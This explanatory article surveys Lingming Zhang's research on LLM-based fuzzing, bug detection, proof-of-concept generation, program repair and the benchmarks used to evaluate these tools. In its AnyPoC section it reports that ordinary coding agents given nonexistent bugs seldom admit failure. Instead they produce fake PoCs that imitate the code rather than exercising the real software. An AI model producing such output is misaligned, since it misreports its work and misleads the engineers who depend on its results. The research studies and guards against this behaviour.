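# Lingming Zhang's research on LLM agents for software repair and security vulnerabilities

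## Zhang's career and his use of language models to generate tests

Lingming Zhang is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on software testing, debugging and repair. His group builds tools that use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, to look for bugs in widely used software, write fixes and, more recently, reproduce security flaws.

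Zhang researched software testing before he worked with language models. In 2021 he won the Early Career Researcher Award from ACM SIGSOFT, the Association for Computing Machinery's software engineering group, for work that included mutation testing, regression testing and fault localization. Mutation testing inserts small artificial bugs into a program and counts how many its tests catch. Regression testing reruns old tests after a change, and fault localization narrows a failure down to the lines that cause it. Zhang joined Illinois in 2020, as Gorrie notes in *Zhang Honored with Grainger College of Engineering Dean's Award for Excellence*.

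From 2022 on, his group turned to LLMs. On his own web page, *Lingming Zhang*, he lists the testing tools TitanFuzz and KNighter and the repair tools ChatRepair and Agentless among the results, and says his research has helped detect more than 1,000 critical bugs and vulnerabilities. His faculty page, Siebel School's *Lingming Zhang*, now lists "AI for Systems and Security" first among his interests. Wranovics (2025), in *CS professor Lingming Zhang given 2025 Google Academic Research Award*, reported that Google was supporting his proposal "Next-Generation Vulnerability Detection in the Era of LLM Agents" with $100,000. Zhang developed the tools with others. He is the last author on the papers below, usually the senior researcher's position, and his co-authors include Chunqiu Steven Xia, Yinlin Deng, Chenyuan Yang, Jiawei Liu and Zijie Zhao.

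### The basic terms

Suppose a program that displays pictures sets aside 256 bytes of memory for a caption. Each picture file includes its caption's length, and the program copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. If a file has a 300-byte caption, the program writes the last 44 bytes into memory used for something else. The missing check is a bug. It is also a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break security, because a stranger can send such a file. If the maintainers do not know about it yet, security researchers call it a zero-day. Once it is public, it may get an entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

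The 300-byte file is a proof of concept (PoC), which shows that the bug is real by triggering it. To turn it into an exploit, an attacker would choose the 44 extra bytes so that the program runs the attacker's code. The extra bytes often land somewhere harmless and have no visible effect, so testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports illegal memory access while the program runs. A patch for this bug would compare the caption's length with 256 before copying.

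An oracle is any automatic check that decides whether a test, a PoC or a patch succeeded. A sanitizer report is enough to confirm the PoC. The patch needs further checks, because a patch that made the program reject every picture would also stop the sanitizer from reporting an error.

An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, running a command or editing a file, reading the output, and choosing its next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a procedure to follow.

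### Fuzzing with language models

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find some that make it fail. A fuzzer can test the picture viewer by flipping random bytes in a valid image file. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular libraries for building neural networks, are much harder to fuzz because their input is a Python program. That program has to pass arrays of numbers with matching shapes from one function to the next, and a random change usually makes it stop with an error before it tests anything interesting.

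Deng, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Fuzzers*, started from the observation that the public code used to train language models contains many valid programs of this kind. For each library function, their tool, TitanFuzz, prompts Codex, an OpenAI model for code, to write a program that imports the library, creates input data and calls the function. Codex writes 25 of these seed programs. TitanFuzz then blanks out part of a seed, for example the arguments of a call or the lines before it, and InCoder, a smaller model that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, writes new code there.

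The best kind of blank differs from function to function, so TitanFuzz learns which to use during the run. For each kind, it keeps a count *S* of valid new programs and a count *F* of failures, both starting at 1. It then draws a random number for each kind from the distribution Beta(*S*, *F*) and uses the kind with the highest draw. Kinds with a good record are chosen most of the time, but those with few trials are still chosen sometimes. On TensorFlow, this produced about twice as many distinct valid programs as choosing at random (5,173 against 2,612). When choosing which program to alter next, TitanFuzz favours those with a high *D* + *U* − *R*, where *D* is the length of the longest chain of operations that feed into one another, *U* is the number of different library functions called, and *R* is the number of repeated calls with the same inputs.

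The harder problem is the oracle, the means of telling whether a program's output is correct, because nobody has written down the right answer for a newly generated program. TitanFuzz therefore runs each program on the main processor (CPU) and again on the graphics processor (GPU), and compares all the intermediate values, with some tolerance for rounding. It also treats crashes as signs of a bug. The comparison revealed a bug in PyTorch's `clamp` function, which should raise any value below a given minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0, the CPU version left negative zero unchanged. Computers treat negative zero as equal to zero, so the error showed only when the program divided 1 by the result and got minus infinity on the CPU and plus infinity on the GPU.

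Deng and colleagues found 65 bugs with TitanFuzz. The libraries' developers confirmed 53 of them, including 41 that were previously unknown, and rejected 8. In one rejected case, the two processors gave different results for a bit shift by a negative number, and the developers considered the difference acceptable. The oracle detects such differences, but a person has to decide whether they are faults. TitanFuzz executed about 21% of PyTorch's lines and 40% of TensorFlow's, compared with 14% and 31% for the best earlier tool.

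A model that imitates ordinary code is limited as a fuzzer because millions of users have already run ordinary code. In *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) addressed this by collecting programs that had triggered bugs from the two libraries' GitHub pages. Their tool, FuzzGPT, shows the model a few of these programs and has it write a plausible bug description, then a program to match. In one case the model described a bug in which a copied array shared memory with its original, then wrote a program that copied an array and changed the original. The copy changed too when the program ran on the CPU, and Google's security team confirmed a vulnerability. FuzzGPT found 76 bugs. Developers confirmed 49 as previously unknown, and TitanFuzz could find only 11 of those 49 even with the same oracles. The drawback was that a lower share of programs ran at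 all, since unusual programs fail more often.

Both tools served only deep-learning libraries. *Fuzz4All* (Xia, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2023) replaced their hand-written prompts with ones generated from documentation. The user supplies a manual page or some example code, and GPT-4 condenses it into several candidate prompts. Fuzz4All tries each candidate in a short trial run and keeps the best. A smaller model, StarCoder, then writes test programs in rounds, each of which adds to the prompt an earlier program and an instruction, such as to alter that program. Across nine systems, including the C compilers GCC and Clang, and six input languages, Fuzz4All covered 36.8% more code on average than the best specialised fuzzers. It found 98 bugs, of which developers confirmed 64 as previously unknown; another 26 were real but already known. Fuzz4All usually detects compiler bugs by checking for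 crashes, so it would miss a bug that makes a compiler produce wrong machine code without crashing.

### Weak tests and wrong code

In the same period the group applied its methods to the tests that researchers used to grade the models themselves. A common benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, each with a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that these tests miss. The task asks for the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a Python type that keeps no order. The elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's few inputs, so the code passed even though it can fail on other inputs.

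Their framework, EvalPlus, generates the missing inputs. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes about 30 awkward inputs per task. EvalPlus then varies them according to their type, such as by adding 1 to a number or dropping an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. For 83 of the tasks, the researchers wrote explicit conditions on valid input so that no program would be penalized for mishandling invalid input. The reference solution serves as the oracle, and a program fails if its output differs from the reference solution's on any input.

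The average number of tests per task rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and nearly every model's score fell. The share of tasks GPT-4 solved at the first attempt dropped from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%. These figures are too old to show how current models perform. The more lasting finding is that weak tests can also reverse a ranking. Two open models built on CodeLlama scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones.

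Liu and colleagues also found errors in 18 of the 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected December 31, 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. They showed that far fewer tests could give a similar result, cutting the suite from an average of 764 tests per task to about 16. They chose these tests using code coverage, planted bugs, as in Zhang's earlier mutation testing, and data on which tests had caught other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on the smaller suite, close to its score on the full one.

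### Checkers for the Linux kernel

Fuzzing and EvalPlus both require running the code, but much of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, consists of drivers that run only with particular hardware attached. Static analysis inspects code without running it, but experts have to write a separate checker for each kind of mistake. Having an LLM read all of the kernel's more than 30 million lines would cost too much.

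In *KNighter*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the model write the checkers instead. Starting from an old patch, the model describes the mistake the patch corrected, plans how to detect it, and writes a checker for the Clang Static Analyzer, an existing analysis program. KNighter then runs the checker on the code before and after the patch and keeps it only if the number of warnings drops. Checkers that pass scan the whole kernel on ordinary processors without further model calls. If a checker raises false alarms, another LLM agent identifies them and the model revises the checker.

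KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 patches, at about $0.24 per patch. With these and a further batch of patches, Yang and colleagues found 92 new kernel bugs that had existed for 4.3 years on average. Developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57, and 16 received CVE numbers. But a static checker produces a warning without a proof of concept. In a manual check of 90 warnings that had passed the LLM filter, 29 (32.2%) were false.

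### AnyPoC: making an agent prove the bug

A false-alarm rate of a third is tolerable for 90 warnings, but LLM agents that read source code directly can produce thousands of bug reports, many of them wrong, and somebody has to check each one. Discarding the reports for which a second agent fails to write a PoC would reduce this work, but only if the agent says when it has failed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, found that ordinary coding agents hardly ever do. Given a report of a bug that does not exist, they tend to produce something that looks like a PoC, such as a standalone program that imitates the supposedly faulty code and never uses the real software.

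AnyPoC splits the job among several agents. An analyzer first checks the report's claims against the source code and documentation. One report on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, alleged that a call with a null pointer and a size of zero had undefined behaviour in the Rust language. The analyzer compared two versions of the Rust documentation, found that the rule had changed, and rejected the report. Reports that survive go to a generator, which writes a PoC, runs it and revises it until it seems to work. The generator then gets a second prompt to rerun the finished PoC and save the logs. Its instructions allow it to give up at either stage.

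The last step guards against the generator wrongly concluding that its PoC works. An independent checker receives the report, the PoC and the logs, but none of the generator's reasoning. It writes down what signal the bug should produce, such as a particular sanitizer error, then runs the PoC in a fresh workspace and looks for that signal. The result of this run overrides the generator's logs. The checker also rejects PoCs that work only under conditions no real user or attacker would meet.

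AnyPoC also keeps a knowledge base, a folder of notes on how to build and test each project. After every attempt, one agent extracts lessons and another filters out those too specific to reuse. Later generators read the notes and rate them from −10 to 10. In a rerun without the analyzer on 96 true reports, the notes raised the number of valid PoCs from 56 to 65 and lowered the cost per report by 7%.

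For the main test, Zhao and colleagues assembled 192 bug reports on seven large systems, half true and half false. They compared AnyPoC with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex (which shares its name with the older model in TitanFuzz). In each comparison, AnyPoC and the agent used the same model and scaffold, so the differences come from AnyPoC's procedure.

| Agent | True reports: valid PoC | True reports: invalid PoC | True reports: rejected | False reports: rejected | Cost per report |
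|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 of 96 | 51 | 2 | 4 of 96 | $2.42 |
| AnyPoC with Claude Code | 62 of 96 | 6 | 28 | 82 of 96 | $5.02 |
| Codex | 47 of 96 | 40 | 9 | 14 of 96 | $1.26 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 61 of 96 | 2 | 33 | 92 of 96 | $2.61 |

Plain Claude Code thus rejected 4% of the false reports and plain Codex 15%, while AnyPoC rejected 85% and 96% with the same two models. The choice of reports favours AnyPoC, because half of the false ones were reports it had rejected earlier and the researchers had then confirmed by hand to be false. But the main result does not depend on that choice. The other half came from human users of the seven systems, and of these 48 reports AnyPoC rejected 40 and 47, while the plain agents rejected 3 and 8.

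The gain in valid PoCs is less even. With Codex, it comes almost entirely from bugs that an LLM reported, for which AnyPoC produced 35 valid PoCs compared with 23. For true bugs that human users reported, the counts were 26 and 24. AnyPoC also rejected about three in ten true reports, so a rejection is weak evidence that the code is sound.

AnyPoC costs roughly twice as much per report as Claude Code. To test whether the extra spending alone explained the difference in results, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Code twice on every report. The two runs together produced valid PoCs for 56 reports, compared with 62 for AnyPoC. They also left 366 candidate PoCs for a person to inspect, compared with 82 for AnyPoC. The extra few dollars per report seem small compared with the cost of an engineer's time to inspect the additional candidates.

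They then used AnyPoC to look for new bugs in 12 systems, including the browsers Firefox and Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. A simple LLM reporter, modelled on KNighter's use of old patches, produced about 2,700 candidate reports. These yielded 121 new bugs, of which developers confirmed 108 and fixed 92. Projects also adopted 46 of the PoCs as regression tests. Most of the 121 were ordinary bugs, and two received CVE numbers. A sanitizer would have missed some of them. For example, one kind of string conversion in Firefox's JavaScript engine gave correct results but always fell back to a slow path. AnyPoC's PoC for this bug was a timing test, in which the affected case took 165 milliseconds and a similar one took 5.

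Three of the authors triaged the pool of reports to arrive at the 121 bugs, and in the 192-report test the researchers judged by hand whether each PoC was valid. The agents had internet access during that test and could have copied a published PoC. Two authors read all the records of the agents' steps and found no case of this, though they concede that a complicated script might have hidden one.

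## Repairing software: from AlphaRepair to Agentless and SWE-RL

The repair tools from Zhang's group all use a language model to propose patches, then run the project's tests to filter out bad ones. The tools differ in the information they give the model and in whether the model or a fixed program determines the next step.

### Filling in the faulty line

In 2022, researchers who trained neural networks for repair usually treated the task as translating buggy code into fixed code. They needed many pairs of buggy and fixed code, which they collected by searching project histories for changes labelled "bug" or "fix". Many of those changes also contained unrelated edits. *Less Training, More Repairing Please* (Xia and Zhang, 2022) introduced AlphaRepair, a tool that doesn't need these pairs. It uses CodeBERT, a model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary code. AlphaRepair hides the faulty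 line and has CodeBERT fill the gap.

AlphaRepair starts from a program, its tests and the position of the faulty line. Suppose the line is `if (size < limit)` and the operator should be `<=`. AlphaRepair blanks out parts of the line in several ways, such as removing all of it or keeping `if (size` and removing the rest. It also includes the original line as a comment. CodeBERT fills each blank in many ways, and AlphaRepair ranks the results by probability, compiles them and runs the tests. A patch that passes every test is called "plausible", but a developer still has to check it because the tests may not cover the case that matters.

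On version 1.2 of Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, AlphaRepair fixed 74 bugs, compared with 68 for the best earlier tool. For that count, AlphaRepair was given the faulty line. When it used automatic fault localization instead, it fixed 50.

AlphaRepair doesn't use failed patches to improve later ones. *Keep the Conversation Going* (Xia and Zhang, 2023) presents ChatRepair, which is built on ChatGPT and includes each failure in the next prompt. The first prompt contains the faulty function with the bad line marked, the name of a failing test, the line where the test failed, and the error message. In one bug, a program printed the null character as `\0` where the test expected `\000`. The error message contained the three zeros, which a model could hardly have guessed from the function alone.

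ChatRepair compiles and tests each patch that ChatGPT returns. If the patch fails, ChatRepair adds the patch and the resulting error to the conversation and prompts ChatGPT again, starting a new conversation after three exchanges. Once a patch passes, ChatRepair requests alternatives, because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. Xia and Zhang compared the patches by hand with the developers' patches and counted only equivalent ones as correct. ChatRepair fixed 162 of 337 bugs at $0.42 each. The same model without test messages or conversation fixed 105. ChatRepair was also given the location of each bug.

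### SWE-bench

Users who report a problem on GitHub rarely know which line causes it or supply a failing test. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, reproduces this situation with resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and must produce a code change. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and the others are regression tests that passed both times. The model gets credit only if all the tests pass.

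Most studies use a subset of SWE-bench. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems, mainly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate. Verified is a narrow sample of software because 231 of its problems, by the blogger Simon Willison's count, come from the web framework Django.

### Agentless

Devin was announced in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer, and many research groups and companies then built their own agents. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng et al., 2024), led jointly by Zhang's students Chunqiu Steven Xia and Yinlin Deng, questioned whether the task needed an agent. The paper argued that the models of the time often misused their tools and were bad at noticing their own mistakes. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, so an early error could misdirect all the later steps, and a person would struggle to find where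 it had gone wrong.

Their alternative runs the same three phases every time, and the model never chooses the next step.

The first phase locates the fault. Agentless gives OpenAI's GPT-4o the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and asks it to list the files most likely to need a change. A separate search finds code close in meaning to the issue text, and Agentless keeps the top three files from the two lists combined. GPT-4o then gets a skeleton of these files, with only the headers of classes and functions, and picks out the relevant ones. Finally, it reads those in full and names the places to edit. It does this last step four times, since its answers vary. These steps narrow the code from about 3,400 lines to 700 and then to about 180, but they sometimes drop the faulty code. The chosen files include the right ones for 82% of issues, while the four sets of edit locations together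 include the right place for 56%.

In the repair phase, GPT-4o writes ten patches for each set of locations, 40 in all. Each patch gives a few lines to find and their replacements, which is cheaper and less error-prone than rewriting a whole file.

The last phase selects one of the 40 patches. GPT-4o first sets aside any existing tests that a correct fix should change, then Agentless runs the rest and keeps the patches that break the fewest. To test for the issue itself, GPT-4o writes 40 candidate tests. Agentless runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't reproduce the problem, and uses the most common of the rest as the reproduction test. Among the patches that pass it, Agentless submits the one that occurs most often, ignoring differences in spacing and comments. If no patch passes, Agentless ignores the reproduction test.

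Voting alone solved 77 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. Adding the regression tests raised this to 81, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 96. For 126 problems, at least one of the 40 patches was correct, so better selection could have solved 30 more. The reproduction tests were a weak check on whether a patch was correct. For 213 issues, GPT-4o wrote a test that reproduced the problem, but only 94 of those tests reported the issue as resolved when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' fix.

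The table compares Agentless with some of the other systems of 2024 on SWE-bench Lite, using the figures that Xia and colleagues collected.

| System | Model | Code published | Solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory Aide | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 43.0% | not reported |
| MentatBot | GPT-4o | no | 38.0% | not reported |
| **Agentless** | GPT-4o | yes | 32.0% | $0.70 |
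| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | yes | 30.7% | not reported |
| CodeR | GPT-4 | no | 28.3% | $3.34 |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | yes | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | yes | 18.3% | $2.53 |

In 2024, Agentless solved more problems with its fixed procedure than any other system with published code, and it cost less than most. Eight closed systems solved more, including MentatBot, which used the same model as Agentless. The closed agents had a clear advantage on issues that contained no clues to the fault's location. On such issues, an agent can keep searching, which Agentless cannot do.

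Zhang notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek used Agentless to show the coding ability of new models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) calls Agentless an AI software engineer, though one with "no autonomy".

### Did the argument hold?

For a while, Agentless performed about as well as agents. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with different scaffolds: 50.8% with Agentless, 49.0% with Anthropic's own set of tools, and 53.0% with the agent OpenHands.

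By the end of 2025 Zhang's own group had moved to the opposite design. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that leaves every decision to the model, including which tools to have. It builds on mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives a model only a command line. Live-SWE-agent adds instructions for writing tools, which are scripts the agent can run, and after every step it prompts the model to consider whether a new tool would help. Earlier self-improving agents rewrote their scaffolds in long training runs before starting on the tasks, at around $22,000 per run in one case, but Live-SWE-agent needs no such training.

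Some of its tools are general. For example, the standard command for replacing text in a file reports success even if the text is not there, so the model wrote an editing script that prints a warning in that case. Others serve a single issue, such as a script that makes library catalogue records readable so the agent could inspect a project's test files.

The paper's best score on SWE-bench Verified was 77.4%, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Zhang's web page gives 79.2% without naming the model. The comparison with mini-SWE-agent is more informative because it isolates the effect of the added prompts. These prompts raised the score from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro and from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But on a sample of 50 problems, they lowered the score of the small model GPT-5-Nano from 44% to 14%, because it failed to identify what the tools were for and got stuck in loops.

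Even the gain for strong models is uncertain. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (Score)*, which collects published results, lists a comparison from April 2026 in which both scaffolds ran Claude Opus 4.5. Live-SWE-agent scored 74.6% and plain mini-SWE-agent scored 76.2%. The difference is 8 problems out of 500, which is too small to show that the tool-building hurts, but the comparison shows no sign of a benefit either.

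Other comparisons suggest that the scaffold matters less as models improve. In February 2026 figures from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 77.8% and 79% on three scaffolds, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 68.4% to 76%. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found a similar pattern on a harder benchmark with larger projects and several programming languages. Moving from a bare command line to OpenAI's Codex tool raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, but raised the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano's from 37.4% to 52.1%. Part of that gain may arise because OpenAI's models and tool suit each other.

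The Agentless paper's argument against complicated scaffolds therefore still holds up, since 100 lines of code now do about as well as far larger systems. Its argument for taking decisions away from the model is less convincing now, because it was based on the weaknesses of 2024 models, and the simple scaffolds that succeed today give the model complete freedom.

### What a SWE-bench score is worth now

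OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore flawed, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%, so 79.2% is close to the practical maximum.

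Models can exceed that ceiling by reproducing memorized fixes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the original fixes for some problems, in some cases word for word. The issues and fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. Memorization inflates absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons between two scaffolds that use the same model, since both benefit from it.

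Xia and colleagues had reported related flaws when they tested Agentless. They read all 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch in the issue text, 10% lacked necessary information and 5% suggested a misleading solution. But removing these problems barely changed the ranking, and Agentless stayed in ninth place.

The same model's score can change with the test setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that better scaffolding, environments and token limits raised results significantly in February 2026. OpenAI recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-Bench Pro, where Live-SWE-agent had scored 45.8%, against 43.6% for SWE-agent with the same model. Harder tests have followed, including Senior SWE-Bench from Snorkel AI (2026), which reported in July that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks. The benchmark has a second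 score that also takes code quality into account.

### Training on open-source code

The tools so far use models without further training, but the group has also trained models, starting with general coding ability. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), led by Zhang's student Yuxiang Wei, addressed a weakness of training data written by language models. If a model invents programming exercises from a short list of examples, the exercises resemble one another. The paper's method, OSS-Instruct, takes 1 to 15 consecutive lines from a random open-source file and has ChatGPT write a problem inspired by them and a solution. For example, from a single line that ran a script called `makeErrorFile.py`, ChatGPT wrote an exercise about generating an error file from a dataset.

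This yielded about 75,000 problems. When Wei and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama-Python on them, its score on HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests rose from 34.1% to 55.5%. Further training on 110,000 exercises from another source brought it to 66.5%, just above ChatGPT's 65.9%. The researchers kept incomplete solutions because they thought a model could still learn from them. The snippets seem to work better as inspiration for problems than as training data, since training directly on functions from open-source projects, paired with their comments, made the model worse.

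SWE-RL, mainly a Meta project, trains a model specifically to repair software. Yuxiang Wei, again the first author, was at both Meta and Illinois, and Zhang was the only author without a Meta affiliation. SWE-RL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The researchers started with about 11 million pull requests, the proposed code changes that developers discuss and merge on GitHub, and left out those from SWE-bench's own projects. From the rest, they chose bug fixes with a linked issue. The model receives the issue and the full text of the relevant files, and writes a patch. The reward is −1 if the patch is in the wrong format, and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the developers' patch.

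The score comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a standard Python tool that finds matching stretches in two texts and computes

similarity = 2*M* / *T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. Take the picture viewer from earlier, which has room for a 256-byte caption, and suppose that the developers added the line `if (n > 256) return;`. For simplicity, compare only this line, which has 20 characters.

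| Model's line | Matching characters | Reward | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if (n > 256) return;` | 20 | 40/40 = 1.00 | yes |
| `if (n > 257) return;` | 19 | 38/40 = 0.95 | no |
| `if (256 < n) return;` | 16 | 32/40 = 0.80 | yes |

The second line still lets a 257-byte caption overflow the memory, yet it gets a higher reward than the third, which does exactly what the developers' line does. SWE-RL samples 16 patches per problem and compares each patch's reward with the group's average. If most of the 16 looked like the second line, the correct third line would score below average, and training would make the model less likely to produce it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage correct solutions that look different from the developers' fix.

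SWE-RL also tested a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. The average reward stayed near zero throughout training because real patches vary too much for the model to match one exactly, whereas partial credit gave the model a signal to learn from.

The trained model, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified using a simplified version of Agentless as its scaffold. In February 2025, this was the best published result for a model with under 100 billion parameters. The score required 500 candidate patches per problem and fell to 33.6% with 20.

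A separate test, which gave each model the right files and one attempt per problem, shows more clearly what the reward contributed. The original Llama solved 5.4%, mostly because it rarely produced a patch in the required format. A version trained to imitate worked solutions got the format right and solved 29.6%. The SWE-RL model, trained with reinforcement learning, solved 34.8%, about five points more than the imitation-trained version. The model also improved from 63.2% to 73.7% on a mathematics benchmark, although this training included no mathematics. Most of that gain came from following the answer format, since the original Llama scored 70.9% under more lenient marking.

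Running the patched program on a 257-byte caption would have distinguished the two disputed lines. Wei and colleagues planned to add this kind of execution to later training, but it requires a working build of every project at the right point in its history, which takes a lot of resources to set up at GitHub's scale.

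## SEC-bench: reproducing and patching known vulnerabilities

Testing a patch for a security bug requires a working build and a proof of concept (PoC) that triggers the bug, but many public bug reports have no PoC or one that doesn't work. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used LLM agents to produce both, then used the results to test other agents. Hwiwon Lee is the first author and Lingming Zhang is the last. Their co-authors are Ziqi Zhang, also at Illinois, and Hanxiao Lu of Purdue University.

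### Building the benchmark with agents

Lee and colleagues started from 38,201 entries in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Scripts followed the links in each entry to bug reports and possible fixes, and 4,836 entries had enough documentation to keep. The benchmark covers only C and C++ programs, for which memory sanitizers are reliable. Dropping the entries without a sanitizer report left 898 candidates.

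SecVerifier, a team of four agents, then worked on each candidate. The manager assigned the work, checked the results and returned inadequate ones with comments. The builder got the vulnerable version to compile. The exploiter looked for a PoC in the bug report and wrote one if it found none. The PoC only had to be an input that triggered the sanitizer error in the report, not a working exploit. The fixer reduced the developers' changes, which often mixed the security fix with unrelated edits, to one patch that stopped the error.

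The builder succeeded for 81.7% of the candidates, the exploiter for 39.4% of those that compiled, and the fixer for 69.2% of those with a working PoC:

898 × 0.817 × 0.394 × 0.692 ≈ 200.

About 734 candidates compiled, 289 of them got a PoC, and 200 of those got a patch. The exploiter had the most trouble with large or poorly documented programs. Only 2 of 48 candidates from the PHP interpreter passed all three stages.

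Lee and colleagues report a cost of $0.87 per instance. This is the cost per attempt, since their costs for individual projects average $0.87 only if failed attempts are included. At that rate, 898 attempts cost about $780, or $3.90 for each of the 200 verified instances. That is still cheap, but it excludes the human inspection that followed.

The paper also compares SecVerifier with a single agent on 50 randomly chosen candidates. SecVerifier verified 13 (26%) and the single agent 7 (14%). The paper reports this as an 85.7% improvement, but the difference is only six candidates. Dividing the work among several agents helped with compiling (90% against 72%) and with patches (81.2% against 58.3%), but hardly at all with PoCs (35.6% against 33.3%).

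Two authors then inspected all the verified instances. They deleted any fixes posted in the bug reports, since an agent could have copied them, and checked that the reference patches did not simply remove the vulnerable code. They also ran each PoC before and after applying its patch and found 17 faulty instances, which they repaired by choosing a different version of the project.

### The two tasks

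In the PoC task, an agent receives the vulnerable code, a description of the bug, the sanitizer's report, and a script that builds the program and runs it on a PoC file. The agent must write this file and succeeds if the sanitizer reports the right type of error at the expected place in the code. The benchmark's website, SEC-bench (2025), describes two harder versions, one without the sanitizer report and one with only the code. The published scores come from the easiest version, so they measure how well agents reproduce known bugs rather than find new ones.

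In the patching task, the agent receives the code, the bug report and a working PoC. The report includes the call stack, a list of the functions active when the program crashed. The patch succeeds if it applies, the code compiles, and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability when the program runs on the PoC.

Unlike SWE-bench, SEC-bench does not run the project's regression tests, so a patch that made the picture viewer reject every picture would pass.

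### Scores in 2025

The best results on all 200 instances came from the scaffold OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 36 working PoCs (18.0%) and 68 successful patches (34.0%). The same model solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified at the time. Lee and colleagues compared more combinations on a subset of 80 instances:

| Model | Task | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
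| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Patch | 33.8% | 31.2% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | Patch | 26.2% | 15.0% | 11.2% |
| o3-mini | Patch | 31.2% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | PoC | 12.5% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | PoC | 3.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | PoC | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.2% |

With SWE-agent, o3-mini did nearly as well as Claude at patching for a tenth of the price ($0.13 per task against $1.29). With OpenHands, it solved fewer than half as many tasks.

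Many of the failures had little to do with security. Patches in an invalid format made up 62% of OpenHands' patching failures. For one bug in the media program GPAC, OpenHands changed about 7,000 lines, while SWE-agent and Aider changed fewer than 10. SWE-agent's patches more often failed to compile, or compiled but didn't fix the crash. Aider often produced no patch because reading large amounts of code used up its token budget.

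PoCs were even harder to produce. Lee and colleagues explain that most of these bugs appear only when certain input bytes have certain values, so an agent has to work out how the program will arrange its memory and which code path each byte will make it take. They think models trained mainly on text are poor at this. The agents also made little use of a debugger, and the information they needed was hard to find in long build logs.

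This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. About 40 of the 200 bugs are in interpreters for Ruby, JavaScript and PHP, where the input is normally a text program. Lee and colleagues don't report a comparison between these and the bugs triggered by media files, which would have been a useful test.

### Noise, selection and memorized fixes

To check that the scores were stable, Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with o3-mini five times. The average was 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which they take as support for the reported values. That spread seems to me too large for fine comparisons. If other combinations vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The 2.6-point gap between SWE-agent and OpenHands with Claude could then easily be due to chance, while o3-mini's drop of almost 19 points is more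 likely to be real.

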